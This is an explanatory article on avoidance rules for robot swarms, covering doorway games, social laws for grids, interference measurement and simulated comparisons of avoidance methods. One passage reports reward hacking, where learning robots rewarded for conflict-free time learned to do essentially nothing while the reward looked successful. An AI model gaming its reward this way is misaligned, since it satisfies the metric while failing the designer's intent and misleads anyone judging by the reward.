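# Cooperation among self-interested robots through designed avoidance rules

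## What it means for robots to be self-interested and to get in each other's way

Robots that work in the same space can get in each other's way. Two carts meet in a warehouse aisle, two drones cross at the same height, or two delivery robots reach a doorway together, and one has to give way. An *avoidance rule* is any instruction, fixed or learned, for what a robot should do when another robot is in its way. Engineers have worked on such rules since the early 1990s. The problem is difficult because a designer normally builds each robot to finish its own job, and what is quickest for one robot can slow down the group.

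The standard test task is foraging, in which a group of robots searches a floor for items and carries them back to a base, often called the nest. Suppose several robots have just dropped off their items and are leaving through a narrow entrance while several others are trying to enter. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, compares the case to a lift, where it is usually better to let people out before stepping in. So the incoming robots should back off. But backing off takes time away from work, so a robot that maximizes its own working time will push forward. When they all push, the entrance jams and fewer items reach the nest.

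A robot is *self-interested* if it chooses the action with the highest payoff to itself, regardless of who defined that payoff. The term doesn't imply malice. In their course slides *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham require only that an agent have its own description of the states of the world it likes and act on it. *Interference* is the loss of working time or output that robots cause each other by sharing space. *Collective utility* measures how well the whole group does, here as the number of items delivered per hour.

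The jam will last as long as no robot in it could do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. A set of choices that meets this condition is called a *Nash equilibrium*. Two small games, with the same two actions but different payoffs, show how much this condition matters.

### A doorway where a convention is enough

Robots A and B reach a passage wide enough for only one. Each either goes or yields. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs can be read as items delivered over the next few minutes.

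| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A yields** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If both robots go, they get stuck in the passage and deliver nothing. If both yield, they stand facing each other for a while and deliver one item each. If only one goes, it delivers three items, and the robot that yielded follows a little later and delivers two.

An outcome is stable if neither robot can gain by switching alone. When both go, A can yield and get 2 items instead of 0. When both yield, A can go and get 3 instead of 1. But when A goes and B yields, A would drop from 3 to 1 by yielding, and B would drop from 2 to 0 by going, so neither switches. The same is true with the roles reversed. These two stable outcomes each give the pair five items in total, the most it can get.

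The designer only has to pick a rule for the doorway, such as "the robot leaving the nest goes first." Nobody needs to enforce such a rule, called a *convention*, because a robot that breaks it while the other follows it does worse. The textbook example, from *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. They can both keep left or both keep right, and it makes no difference which. At the doorway, the robots' interests conflict slightly, since the one that goes first delivers more. Two owners might well argue over which convention to adopt, but neither would profit from breaking it once it was in place.

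The rule also has to refer to something that differs between the two robots. Identical robots running identical code, each with the same view of the other, will both go or both yield. The rule can use which robot is leaving and which is entering, which is on the left and which is on the right, or which has the lower serial number.

Without a convention, each robot might as well toss a coin to decide whether to go or yield. If B goes half the time, then going is worth 1.5 to A on average (half of 0 plus half of 3), and yielding is also worth 1.5 (half of 2 plus half of 1). Neither robot can gain by changing its odds, so tossing coins is also a Nash equilibrium, in *mixed strategies*. It is a bad equilibrium because a quarter of the meetings end in a jam, another quarter end in a standoff, and the pair delivers three items on average instead of five.

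### A doorway where pushing always pays

In a slightly wider passage, two robots can get past each other if both slow down and keep to the side. A robot that goes now drives down the middle, and one that yields makes room.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B yields, A delivers four items by going and three by yielding. If B goes, A delivers one item by going and none by yielding. A therefore delivers one more item by going, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to go, which delivers two items in total, while both yielding would deliver six.

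This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown introduce with an example of two internet users. TCP, the protocol that governs internet traffic, makes a computer send data more slowly when the network is congested. If both users run it correctly, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run a defective version that never slows down, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. Writing the delays as negative payoffs and adding four to each gives the second doorway table.

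The *price of anarchy* measures this damage by dividing the best achievable collective utility by that of the worst equilibrium. Here it is 6 divided by 2, or 3. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, defined it for costs, as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. In one of their examples, which applies equally well to robots choosing between aisles, two senders with equal loads each pick one of two identical links by coin toss. They pick the same link half the time, so the busier link carries 1.5 loads on average, compared with 1 if they had spread out. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many senders there are.

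This ratio is informative when the payoffs count something with a real zero, such as deliveries. Adding 100 to every payoff in the second table doesn't change the robots' choices, but it lowers the ratio from 3 to 206/202, or about 1.02. Using the ratio also means assuming that the players reach an equilibrium, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, considers a serious enough drawback to call for bounds that don't need the assumption. Robots may not reach one. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, recount earlier foraging experiments in which individual robots often kept switching between avoidance methods and never settled on one.

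What would get the robots in the second table to yield? Announcing a rule will not, and neither will letting them talk it over first, since each still delivers more by breaking the agreement. The designer can build the rule in, so that driving down the middle is no longer among the robot's options. Someone can enforce it: pushing always gains exactly one item, so any fine larger than one item makes yielding the better choice. Someone can pay for it, with a bonus of the same size for yielding. Or the designer can write it into the reward, for instance by crediting each robot with the pair's total. A robot facing one that yields then gets 6 for yielding and 4 for going, and facing one that goes it gets 4 for yielding and 2 for going. Yielding is better either way. (Difference rewards and potential games, which came into robotics later, are more refined versions of this last idea.)

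Repeated encounters might also encourage cooperation, but a designer would be unwise to count on them. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that rational players may cooperate if they will meet an unlimited or uncertain number of times, and robots on a shared floor do meet repeatedly. But Kaminka describes the members of a swarm as essentially anonymous and replaceable, and a robot that cannot recognise the one that pushed past it earlier has no good way to retaliate.

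Finding out which of the two tables describes a real doorway requires measuring what happens when both robots push. If they stay wedged until somebody frees them, pushing against another pusher is worthless and the first table applies. If they scrape through after half a minute, the second table may well apply, in which case a convention that worked perfectly at a narrow door will fail at this wider one.

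### What a robot can find out by itself

Designers rarely know the payoffs in advance, so one option is to let the robots learn them by trial. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, treat every impending collision as one round. The robot selects an avoidance action and receives the reward when the collision ends or, at the latest, when the next one begins. In the simplest version, the robot keeps one running estimate for each action. Suppose the estimate for backing off is 8 and the reward this time is 12. With a step size of one quarter, the estimate moves a quarter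 of the way towards 12 and becomes 9. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it must sometimes try another, or it would never learn that an estimate was wrong.

The natural reward would be collective utility, but a robot cannot measure it while working. Kaminka and Douchan assume robots that can sense the direction of neighbours within a short range and read their own clocks, with no radio contact. Such a robot cannot count the items arriving at the nest when it is far away. At the nest entrance, whether it should back off depends on which robots are carrying something, how close each is to dropping it off, and what others are doing out of its view. It also does not know how many robots there are. Even with a perfect count of deliveries, it could not know whether its last move helped, because the count might have risen for unrelated reasons. The designer therefore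 has to base the reward on something the robot can measure on board. Much of the recent work uses time, on the assumption that more working time means more deliveries.

Small robots also have very little memory for learning. Shtossel and Kaminka give the example of a robot that sits at the centre of a five-by-five grid and records only whether each of the other 24 cells is occupied. Even this gives 16,777,216 possible situations, while the Pololu 3pi, one of the off-the-shelf robots they list, has 2 kilobytes of memory.

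Even if a transmitter at the nest did broadcast the count, and every robot received the group's total as its reward, self-interested robots could still settle on a Nash equilibrium that is not the best outcome for the group. Imagine two robots on a ring-shaped track that deliver ten items an hour if both drive clockwise, six if both drive anticlockwise, and none if they meet head-on. Once both are driving anticlockwise, neither can improve the total by turning round alone, so they stay at six. Kaminka holds that the equilibrium would be the best outcome for the group, since each robot's reward is the same as the group's. But Kaminka and Douchan themselves cite work by Claus and Boutilier from 1998 in which learners with identical payoffs settled on equilibria that were not the best available. A shared reward removes the incentive to push at the wide doorway, but it does not ensure that the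 robots reach the best of several equilibria.

### Three things called self-interest

Papers on robots use "self-interested" for three different situations, and a remedy for one may be no use in another.

The most common kind of self-interested robot maximises a local reward that one designer wrote for the whole team. The designer wants deliveries, but the robot gets credit for something it can measure, such as its own working time. Its self-interest is a design decision that the same person can revise. Most swarm experiments use robots of this kind. Kaminka and Douchan say that almost all studies of foraging swarms, including their own, assume fully cooperative robots whose troubles come from limited abilities. The robots pushing at the nest are an example, since each one's reward goes wrong only because other robots share the floor.

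A designer can have good reasons to give a robot a goal other than the designer's own. One is that the designer may observe more than the robot does, a case that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for in its formal treatment of designers and agents with separate goals. Another is that an agent with limited abilities can serve the designer's goal better by pursuing something else, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). In one of their simulations, a "bird" searched three dead-end corridors for worms that it could see only when it was on top of them. When its reward was the designer's goal, worms eaten, the bird ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 eaten by a bird that moved at random. The best reward the researchers found put most of its weight on actions the bird had not taken recently and only a little on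 eating, and with it the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. (A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked managed 0.1153.) The simulation involved one bird rather than a swarm, but the result suggests that copying the designer's goal into a robot is not always the safe choice.

A robot can also be self-interested on behalf of an owner. For example, two delivery companies might send robots into the same lobby. The robots in each fleet may cooperate perfectly with one another, but the companies' interests conflict. Kaminka and Douchan describe a small recent literature on robots from different organisations, which need incentives to cooperate and ways to coordinate without revealing private information. In the wide doorway example, neither company can stop the other's robots from pushing or change what those robots are rewarded for. Unless someone with authority over both fleets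 steps in, the only remaining way to influence the other's robots is payment.

Finally, people call a trained robot selfish when its learned behaviour departs from what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains that a designer writes a reward with certain training situations in mind, and in a new situation the same reward can favour behaviour the designer never wanted. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the goal, interpreted in light of the situations the reward was meant for. A related failure is *reward hacking*, which *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes as behaviour that satisfies the reward as written but not the intent of the activity.

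Kaminka reports that in the swarm experiments, the robots' reward rose with the time they spent free of conflicts, on the assumption that they would get work done in that time. Occasionally, the program that was supposed to do the work was ineffective, and the robots learned to move about doing "essentially nothing". This happened without owners competing or robots having to push past each other. Judged by the reward, the run would have looked like a success, and only a count of the items in the nest would have revealed the failure.

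## Traffic laws fixed before the robots run, from 1992

Designers can get robots to yield at a doorway by removing the option of pushing before any robot starts to move. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this approach for mobile robots at a planning conference in 1992. At the time, researchers at Stanford hoped to put about 100 robots in a new building, with department members programming them individually. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and nobody wanted to reprogram the rest whenever one joined or left. The robots could have settled conflicts as they arose, by appealing to a central controller or negotiating. But Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) warn in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* that conflicts might be so frequent that appeals would swamp the controller, or that the robots would have to negotiate at every step.

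They suggested a *social law*, which forbids certain actions in certain states and which all agents obey. Each agent has a set of states, such as its possible positions on the floor, and a set of actions. The law is a list of pairs (*a*, *φ*), each meaning that no agent may take action *a* in a state where condition *φ* holds. For example, a pair might forbid driving left in an odd-numbered row. The designer also chooses *focal* states, which an agent may need to reach, such as loading stations. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law.

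Each ban makes other robots easier to predict but also removes a move that a robot may need. A law against all motion, for example, would prevent every collision but keep every robot from reaching its destination.

### Three laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz tried the idea on a floor divided into *n* by *n* cells, like the aisles of a warehouse. On each tick of a shared clock, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell. From time to time, a robot receives a target cell that it must visit.

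If the robots cannot sense each other, a law can send them all along one closed path that winds through every cell. Every robot moves one cell per tick, so none catches up with another. But trips can be long, and on a 10 by 10 grid a robot must take 99 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

Robots that can sense others one cell away can do better. For them, Shoham and Tennenholtz lay out a coarser grid of one-way lanes, separated by blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* cells, where *m* is the number of robots. Odd-numbered rows run right and even-numbered rows run left, while odd-numbered columns run down and even-numbered columns run up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the robot in the column goes first. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times, *k*, before it enters the block that contains its target.

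The robot enters the block at the left end of the lowest row and drives right. When it finds another robot in front of it, or reaches the end of the row, it stops and waits for 2*n* + *ckm* ticks, where *c* is the time a robot needs for its first move from a standstill. This gives the other robots time to cross the floor and finish their own stops. The robot then drives from the end of the row to the far corner of the block in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, passing through its target on the way, and returns to the lanes.

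Robots cannot collide head-on in the lanes because every lane is one-way, and the priority rule lets only one robot into a junction at a time. Inside a block, every route from the end of the row to the far corner has the same length. A robot that set off earlier is therefore always closer to the corner than one that set off later, so the two can never be in the same cell.

A trip that takes *t* ticks on an empty floor takes at most *t* + 2*n* ticks under this law, plus terms that matter less as the floor grows. A trip of *n* cells can therefore take about three times as long as on an empty floor, but it uses little more energy because a robot can switch off while it waits. If robots can restart easily, the designer can drop the long wait, and the trip takes about *ct* ticks, which is 50% longer than on an empty floor when *c* is 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate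 quickly might be more useful than a sophisticated communication scheme. But the law works for only a few robots. Its guarantees hold when the number of robots, *m*, grows no faster than the square root of *n*, which suggests about ten robots on a floor of 100 by 100 cells.

For more crowded floors they proposed a one-way loop. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, describe a variant that is easy to work through by hand. Robots drive down the leftmost column, right along the bottom row, and then back to the top-left corner by any route made of moves up and left. They may not re-enter the leftmost column before the top row. On a 4 by 4 grid, each cell can carry a number that counts the steps since the top-left corner:

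| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 0 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| **Second row** | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| **Third row** | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **Bottom row** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Every legal move raises a robot's number by one, with 11 followed by 0. For example, a robot on the 8 in the third row can move up or left, and both cells are numbered 9. If the robots start on different numbers, they stay on different numbers, so no two can meet in a cell. Since there are twelve numbers, the grid can hold twelve robots, and none of them needs to see the others. An *n* by *n* grid can hold 4(*n* − 1) robots.

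From the bottom-right corner, a robot can reach any cell in the top row or the interior as quickly as on an empty floor. Other trips are much longer. A robot going from the 8 at the right edge to the 7 just below it needs 11 steps instead of 1. The worst case is a robot going from the 9 in the third row to the 10 in the top row. It is already too far left, so it has to finish the circuit and come round again, which takes 13 steps instead of 3. On larger grids the longest trip is 5*n* − 7 steps.

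| Law | What a robot must sense | Robots on an *n* by *n* grid | Length of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | Its own position | One in every cell | Up to *n*² − 1 |
| Coarse grid | Robots one cell away | About √*n* | About *t* + 2*n* at most |
| Loop | Its own position | 4(*n* − 1) | Up to 5*n* − 7 |

### Permissive laws and simple laws

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz offer designers two ways to rank useful laws. A useful law is *minimal* if no other useful law forbids strictly less. It is *simple* if the number of kinds of situation a robot must tell apart to obey it cannot be reduced. A minimal law leaves robots free to adapt when their goals change, and robots with poor sensors can follow a simple law.

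The two aims conflict on a circular track with stations, where each robot can see the two stations ahead of it and the two behind. The law "always move clockwise" is as simple as a law can be, but on a track with 20 stations, a robot needs 19 moves to reach the station just behind it. A more permissive law bans a robot from standing still when another robot is directly behind it, and from reversing unless both stations behind it are free. This law is still safe, since a robot with another directly behind it has to move forward. It is also minimal, and it lets a robot with free track behind it back up one station in one move. However, a robot whose rear sensor fails may reverse into another robot, which cannot happen under the clockwise law.

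Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for this track is both minimal and simple. The loop law for the grid is both, so whether the two properties conflict depends on the shape of the floor. They also show that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether a useful law would stay useful if the designer lifted one of its bans.

### Getting a computer to find the law

People designed all of these laws by hand. A program that generates a useful law from a description of the agents would be more convenient, but Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is *NP-complete*. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

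Their proof turns a logical formula into a route. For the formula "(x or y or not-z) and (not-x or y or z)", an agent has to get from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, with one step for each bracket. It can take the first step with the action "x", "y" or "not-z", but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. Using "x" for the first step therefore means banning "not-x", which is then unavailable for the second. The designer can instead ban "not-y" so that the agent can use "y" for both steps. With hundreds of brackets, a ban that makes one step possible may rule out actions needed for several others. Finding a useful law is as hard as finding true-or-false values that satisfy the whole formula, which is a standard hard problem.

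A designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots run, so a slow computation may be acceptable. Some cases are also easier. In *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots*, Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz (1997) give an algorithm that produces useful laws for grid-like floors with obstacles anywhere, as long as no single cell is the only link between two parts of the floor. The general problem is still NP-complete with the more expressive laws that Galimullin and Kuijer study in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, where a ban can depend on what groups of agents are able to bring about.

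Later researchers tested laws with automated planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017) considered agents that each plan as if alone, with a scheduler that then decides who acts next. A law is *robust* if every agent reaches its goal whichever workable plans the agents choose and whatever order the scheduler picks. Robustness is stricter than usefulness, which requires only that each agent have one plan that works. The planner searches for a set of plans and an order that end in a conflict. If it finds them, the law is not robust.

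Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, built a search on this test. Their program starts with no bans and adds one at a time. With 800 actions there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible laws, far too many to check individually, but each failed test narrows the search. If the planner finds a conflict that involves 30 actions, any robust law must ban at least one of those 30, and the program can ignore the other 770 for now. If a ban leaves some agent unable to reach its goal even when alone, more bans cannot help, so the program abandons that branch.

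They tried eight versions of the search on 91 problems from five families, including rovers, taxis and lorry deliveries. Most were benchmarks for cooperating agents, which they adapted so that each agent had its own goal and could reach it without help. The tests used no physical robots. With about half an hour of searching per problem, the eight versions together settled 22 of the 91, finding a robust law for 18 and proving that none exists for 4. The best single version, which favoured banning actions that had often appeared in earlier conflicts, settled 18. Some of the laws were much stricter than necessary. In one problem about planes carrying passengers, a search that tried the shortest laws first found one with 4 bans, while a search that kept adding bans until the law worked returned one with 48.

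The same group has since extended the test from facts that are either true or false to quantities that vary (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings*).

### Why a self-interested robot would obey

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every robot obeys, and left open how much damage rogue agents could do. The assumption is reasonable when one designer writes all the code, but less so when the robots have different owners. In the 4 by 4 loop, a robot on cell 8 at the right edge could save ten steps by driving straight down to cell 7. With all twelve robots running, it would collide with the robot coming up from cell 6. With only two or three robots, cells 6 and 7 are usually empty, so the shortcut usually works. Robots therefore have the most reason to cheat when the floor is quiet, which is also when cheating does the least harm.

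In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) asked which laws cautious agents would obey voluntarily. A cautious agent judges an action by its worst possible result. Tennenholtz suggests this approach suits a contractor who must guarantee a customer a fixed set of completed jobs. A *stable* law guarantees each agent some minimum payoff, and no forbidden action guarantees more as long as the other agent obeys. The permitted actions must also be equally good, or an agent would ignore some of them.

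A law can be stable even when no convention is. Suppose two robots choose among four aisles, and each delivers one item if both keep to aisles A and B. A robot in aisle D delivers two items if the other is in A and none if the other is in B. A robot in aisle C delivers two if the other is in B and none if the other is in A. If a convention sends one robot down A, the other knows it can deliver two items from D, so it goes there. If a law instead allows both A and B, neither robot knows which of them the other will use. A robot that chose C or D might then deliver nothing, so a cautious one stays out of both.

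This depends heavily on the robots being cautious. If D yielded three items instead of two, and the other robot used A and B equally often, D would bring 1.5 items on average, against 1 for obeying. A cautious robot would still obey, but one that learns from average rewards, like the foraging robots described earlier, would soon start using D. Some games have no stable law, and finding a stable law is also NP-complete. At the wide doorway, where a robot always does better by pushing, the only stable law is that both robots push.

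Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, consider machines whose designers work for different organisations. Before the machines meet, the designers agree on a protocol for making deals, which each accepts because it expects to gain from it. Each designer may then program its machine to get the best deal it can within the protocol. Rosenschein, in *Consenting Agents*, adds that different kinds of encounter call for different protocols.

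The protocol should be efficient, stable, simple and symmetric. *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making* describes an outcome as efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse, and strategies as stable if they form a Nash equilibrium and simple if a machine can compute them in reasonable time. A symmetric protocol does not favour a machine because of who owns it.

At the narrow doorway, "the robot leaving goes first" has all four properties, provided that both companies' robots leave about as often as they enter. "Company A's robots go first" is efficient, stable and simple, but company B would have no reason to agree to it. A company could exploit "the lower serial number goes first", which looks fair, by numbering its robots from zero. An owner can follow a rule exactly and still change the facts it depends on. Fleets that share streets and airspace today face the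 same problem.

### Situations that the law left out

The main objection to fixing a law in advance is that the designer has to foresee everything the robots will meet. In the loop law, every circuit passes through the bottom-left corner. If a robot breaks down there, the next one drives into it, because the law assumes that robots never stop and doesn't require them to look. The laws that Nir and colleagues' program finds fit one starting position and one set of goals, so a new list of deliveries may need a new search. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that designing a law in advance can be impossible when the designer doesn't know what the agents will be like, or when the agents change over time. They had already begun experiments on whether agents could arrive at conventions by trial and error, without a designer.

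Because the traffic law is fixed in advance, the robots don't have to communicate while they run. They don't need radios, spend no time negotiating, and don't depend on a central controller that can fail or fall behind. A programmer needs to know the law, but not the goals or plans of other people's robots. New robots can join without changes to the existing ones, up to the number the law can accommodate.

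Tennenholtz points out that a law can also include a procedure for resolving the conflicts it fails to prevent. On the loop, the robots could have a sensor that detects a stalled robot ahead and a rule for what to do next. They would then spend part of their working time on avoidance again, and the only way to find out how much is to run them and measure it.

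## Measuring interference and comparing avoidance methods, from 1997

A designer choosing between avoidance rules needs to know the drawbacks of each. In *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, Goldberg and Matarić (1997) proposed measuring the interference between robots and using the result to compare their control programs. By 2008 it was clear that no single avoidance method did best in every such comparison, so designers could not settle on one for every robot.

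### Three ways to share a delivery corner

Goldberg and Matarić's later report, *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, describes experiments with four robots in an 11-by-14-foot pen. The robots had to find small metal pucks and take them to a "home" area in one corner. A trial ended when they had delivered 14 of the 27 pucks.

In the *homogeneous* controller, all four robots ran the same program, and a robot that found a puck took it home immediately. In the *pack* controller, only one robot could deliver at a time. A robot that found a puck stopped, listened to the radio for about six seconds, broadcast a request to deliver, and waited about ten seconds more. It then delivered the puck unless a higher-ranked robot had also made a request. In the *caste* controller, three robots dropped their pucks at a line near the corner, and the fourth carried them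 the rest of the way.

To measure interference, Goldberg and Matarić added up the collisions at each point on the floor over a whole trial. With the homogeneous controller, the map had a peak near home, where several robots tried to deliver at once. The other two controllers lowered that peak. The researchers also recorded how long each robot's avoiding routine was active. The table gives averages over five trials.

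| Controller | Time to deliver 14 pucks | Deliveries per hour | Collisions | Collisions per minute | Share of time spent avoiding | Distance driven by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 549 s | 92 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 27% | 475 ft |
| Pack | 1,081 s | 47 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 22% | 623 ft |
| Caste | 1,447 s | 35 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 32% | 1,227 ft |

The homogeneous robots collided most often per minute, yet they delivered almost twice as fast as the pack. The pack robots avoided collisions partly by standing still with their motors off for at least 16 seconds per find. Other robots caused this delay, but collision counts and records of avoiding manoeuvres are not designed to measure it.

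Goldberg and Matarić recommended the pack controller where collisions could damage the robots, and the homogeneous controller where time or battery power is scarce. They rejected the caste controller altogether. They concluded that the share of time spent avoiding is a good estimate of interference, because it had a correlation of 0.995 with the number of collisions. That figure comes from only three controllers, so it is weak evidence. But the share of time is practical to use, because a robot can measure it with its own clock.

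The robots were fragile, and several failed in almost every trial. If a robot was silent on the radio for a long time, the other pack robots assumed it had broken down and stopped waiting for it. If the radios had failed completely, every robot would have assumed it was alone, and the pack would have behaved like the homogeneous group.

### How many robots a floor can take

Four robots are too few to show what happens as the floor gets crowded, and testing every group size with real robots takes a long time. In *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, Lerman and Galstyan (2002) used equations instead. Such models track the average number of robots that are searching, carrying or avoiding, rather than the path of each robot. If the robots only pick items up, a larger group always collects more in total, although each robot collects less. If they also have to bring the items home,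 the total rises up to a certain group size and then falls.

Total deliveries fall when an extra robot reduces the others' deliveries by more than it adds. For example, ten robots that each need 60 seconds per delivery bring in ten items a minute. An eleventh robot raises that number only if the time per delivery stays below 66 seconds.

*A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance* (Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues, 2008) described mixed experimental evidence on whether adding robots eventually lowers a group's output. In one set of experiments, which used at most five robots, each additional robot added less than the one before, but total output did not fall. Five robots may have been too few to reach the peak. In two other sets, output dropped once the group passed a certain size.

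### Contests for right of way

When two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for both, one has to back out. Many animals settle such conflicts with threatening displays instead of fights. In 2000, Vaughan and colleagues gave robots a stylised contest of this kind, in which each robot chooses an aggression level and the more aggressive one passes. In *Rage Amongst the Machines*, a thesis supervised by Vaughan, Zuluaga (2005) reports that the contests reduced interference and improved the team's performance, but that no method for setting the aggression level had done better than choosing it at random.

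A random level is useful because it makes two identical robots behave differently. To do better, a method has to choose the robot that will lose less time by backing out. Suppose a corridor takes ten seconds to drive through, and robot A has been in it for eight seconds when it meets robot B, which has been in it for two. If B backs out, it loses four seconds, two reversing and two later returning to the same spot. If A backs out, it loses sixteen. Choosing at random loses ten seconds on average, while letting the robot that has been inside longer pass always loses four.

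Zuluaga tested two rules based on what a robot has already invested. Under *global investment*, a robot's aggression depends on the effort it has put into its current task. Under *local investment*, it depends on the time the robot has spent in an area where conflicts are likely, such as the corridor. The two can differ. For example, a robot that has crossed the whole building and just entered the corridor has a large global investment but a small local one, so it would lose little by backing out.

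Zuluaga measured the amount of goods that six simulated robots transported around an office-like building. Global investment significantly outperformed random choice only in some special circumstances. At a simple doorway, for instance, it may make no difference which robot wins. Local investment improved on global investment. Zuluaga also found local investment effective with real robots, on a loop with two corridors that only one robot could pass through at a time.

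Both rules can fail when a single robot meets a queue. It usually takes less effort for the single robot to back out than for the whole queue to reverse, but the single robot may have invested more than the robot at the front of the queue. Without communication, neither of these two robots can tell how many are waiting behind the other. Zhang and Vaughan later extended the best earlier aggression rule to dynamic teams of robots and reported the best performance so far on this transport task.

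These contests work only if robots set their aggression honestly. A robot that always chose the maximum would almost always win the corridor. An owner competing with other owners would have a reason to program a robot this way, but this is not a problem when one designer programs the whole team.

A simpler approach is to give priority to robots that are carrying something. Researchers tested this with simulated robots that forage like ants, laying a scent trail from the food to the nest for others to follow. The trail brought the robots onto the same narrow route, and following it did not by itself increase the number of trips they completed. The researchers then tried every combination of backing off and staying put for robots that were searching, carrying food home or following the trail out. The robots did best when those carrying food stayed put and the others backed off.

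This is the reverse of the rule for the crowded nest entrance, where incoming robots should let others out first because the robots inside have to leave before anyone else can deliver. On the trail, robots have room to step aside, and the loaded robots are the ones about to complete a delivery.

### Seven methods and up to thirty robots

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared seven methods in a simulator. The robots foraged for nine minutes on a floor of about 10 by 10 metres with 40 pucks, half of which moved at random. The researchers ran each method 100 times at every group size from 1 to 30, for a total of 21,000 trials. None of the methods used communication.

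| Method | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Noise | Steers away when it predicts a collision, with a random element added to its direction |
| Aggression | Close to another robot, chooses at random in every cycle between driving on and backing away for 10 seconds |
| Repel | Drives directly away from the nearest robot for 50 seconds |
| TimeRand | Does nothing until it has been stuck for 10 seconds, then wanders at random for 15 |
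| TimeRepel | Does nothing until it has been stuck for 15 seconds, then backs up for 5 |
| Stuck | Does nothing |
| Gothru | Drives through other robots, which is possible only in a simulation |

The Aggression method uses only repeated coin tosses, with no investment rule. At ten cycles per second, the chance that two robots both keep driving for half a second is about one in a thousand.

Noise was most effective in groups of up to 7 robots, and Repel did best in groups larger than 17. Aggression did very well in between. With 10 robots, it collected over 30 pucks on average, compared with about 20 for Noise and fewer than 8 for Stuck. Its average peaked at 30.84 pucks with 13 robots. Only the ghostly Gothru robots kept collecting more pucks as the group grew to 30 robots. With every other method, output peaked and then often dropped sharply.

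A designer who had tested only ten robots would therefore have chosen Aggression, which was the wrong choice for five or twenty-five. The best setting within a method also depended on team size. When Rosenfeld and colleagues varied how long the Repel robots drove away, 5 seconds worked best with up to 10 robots, 10 seconds with 10 to 15, 20 seconds with 15 to 20, and 50 seconds with more than 20.

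They explain the pattern by the density of robots around home, defined as the share of the floor within a given distance of home that robots cover. For example, three robots within 1.5 metres, each covering 0.20 square metres, take up 0.60 of about 7.1 square metres, a density of 0.08. Robots block one another when the density is too high, and when it is too low they spend time far from home that they could have used to deliver. A small group therefore needs a method that keeps robots close to home, while a large group needs one that spreads them out.

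The measurements support this explanation. Groups of 10 robots using Aggression and groups of 30 using Repel had nearly the same densities, with robots covering about 18% of the floor within half a metre of home and 15% within one metre. The researchers then removed the shared destination by letting robots deposit each puck where they found it. Output no longer fell as the groups grew, and most methods performed about equally well.

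### Counting the whole cost of avoidance

Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed a broader measure than collisions, the *combined coordination cost*. It includes everything a robot spends on preventing conflicts as well as on resolving them, so it would count the pack robots' waiting time. For robot *i*, the cost is

*Cᵢ = P₁Cᵢ¹ + P₂Cᵢ² + … + PₜCᵢᵗ*

Each *Cᵢʲ* is the amount of one resource, such as time or fuel, that the robot spends on coordination. Each *Pⱼ* is the weight of that resource, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose time and fuel are converted to a common unit and given weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A robot that spends 100 units of time and 50 units of fuel on coordination then has a cost of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50, or 85.

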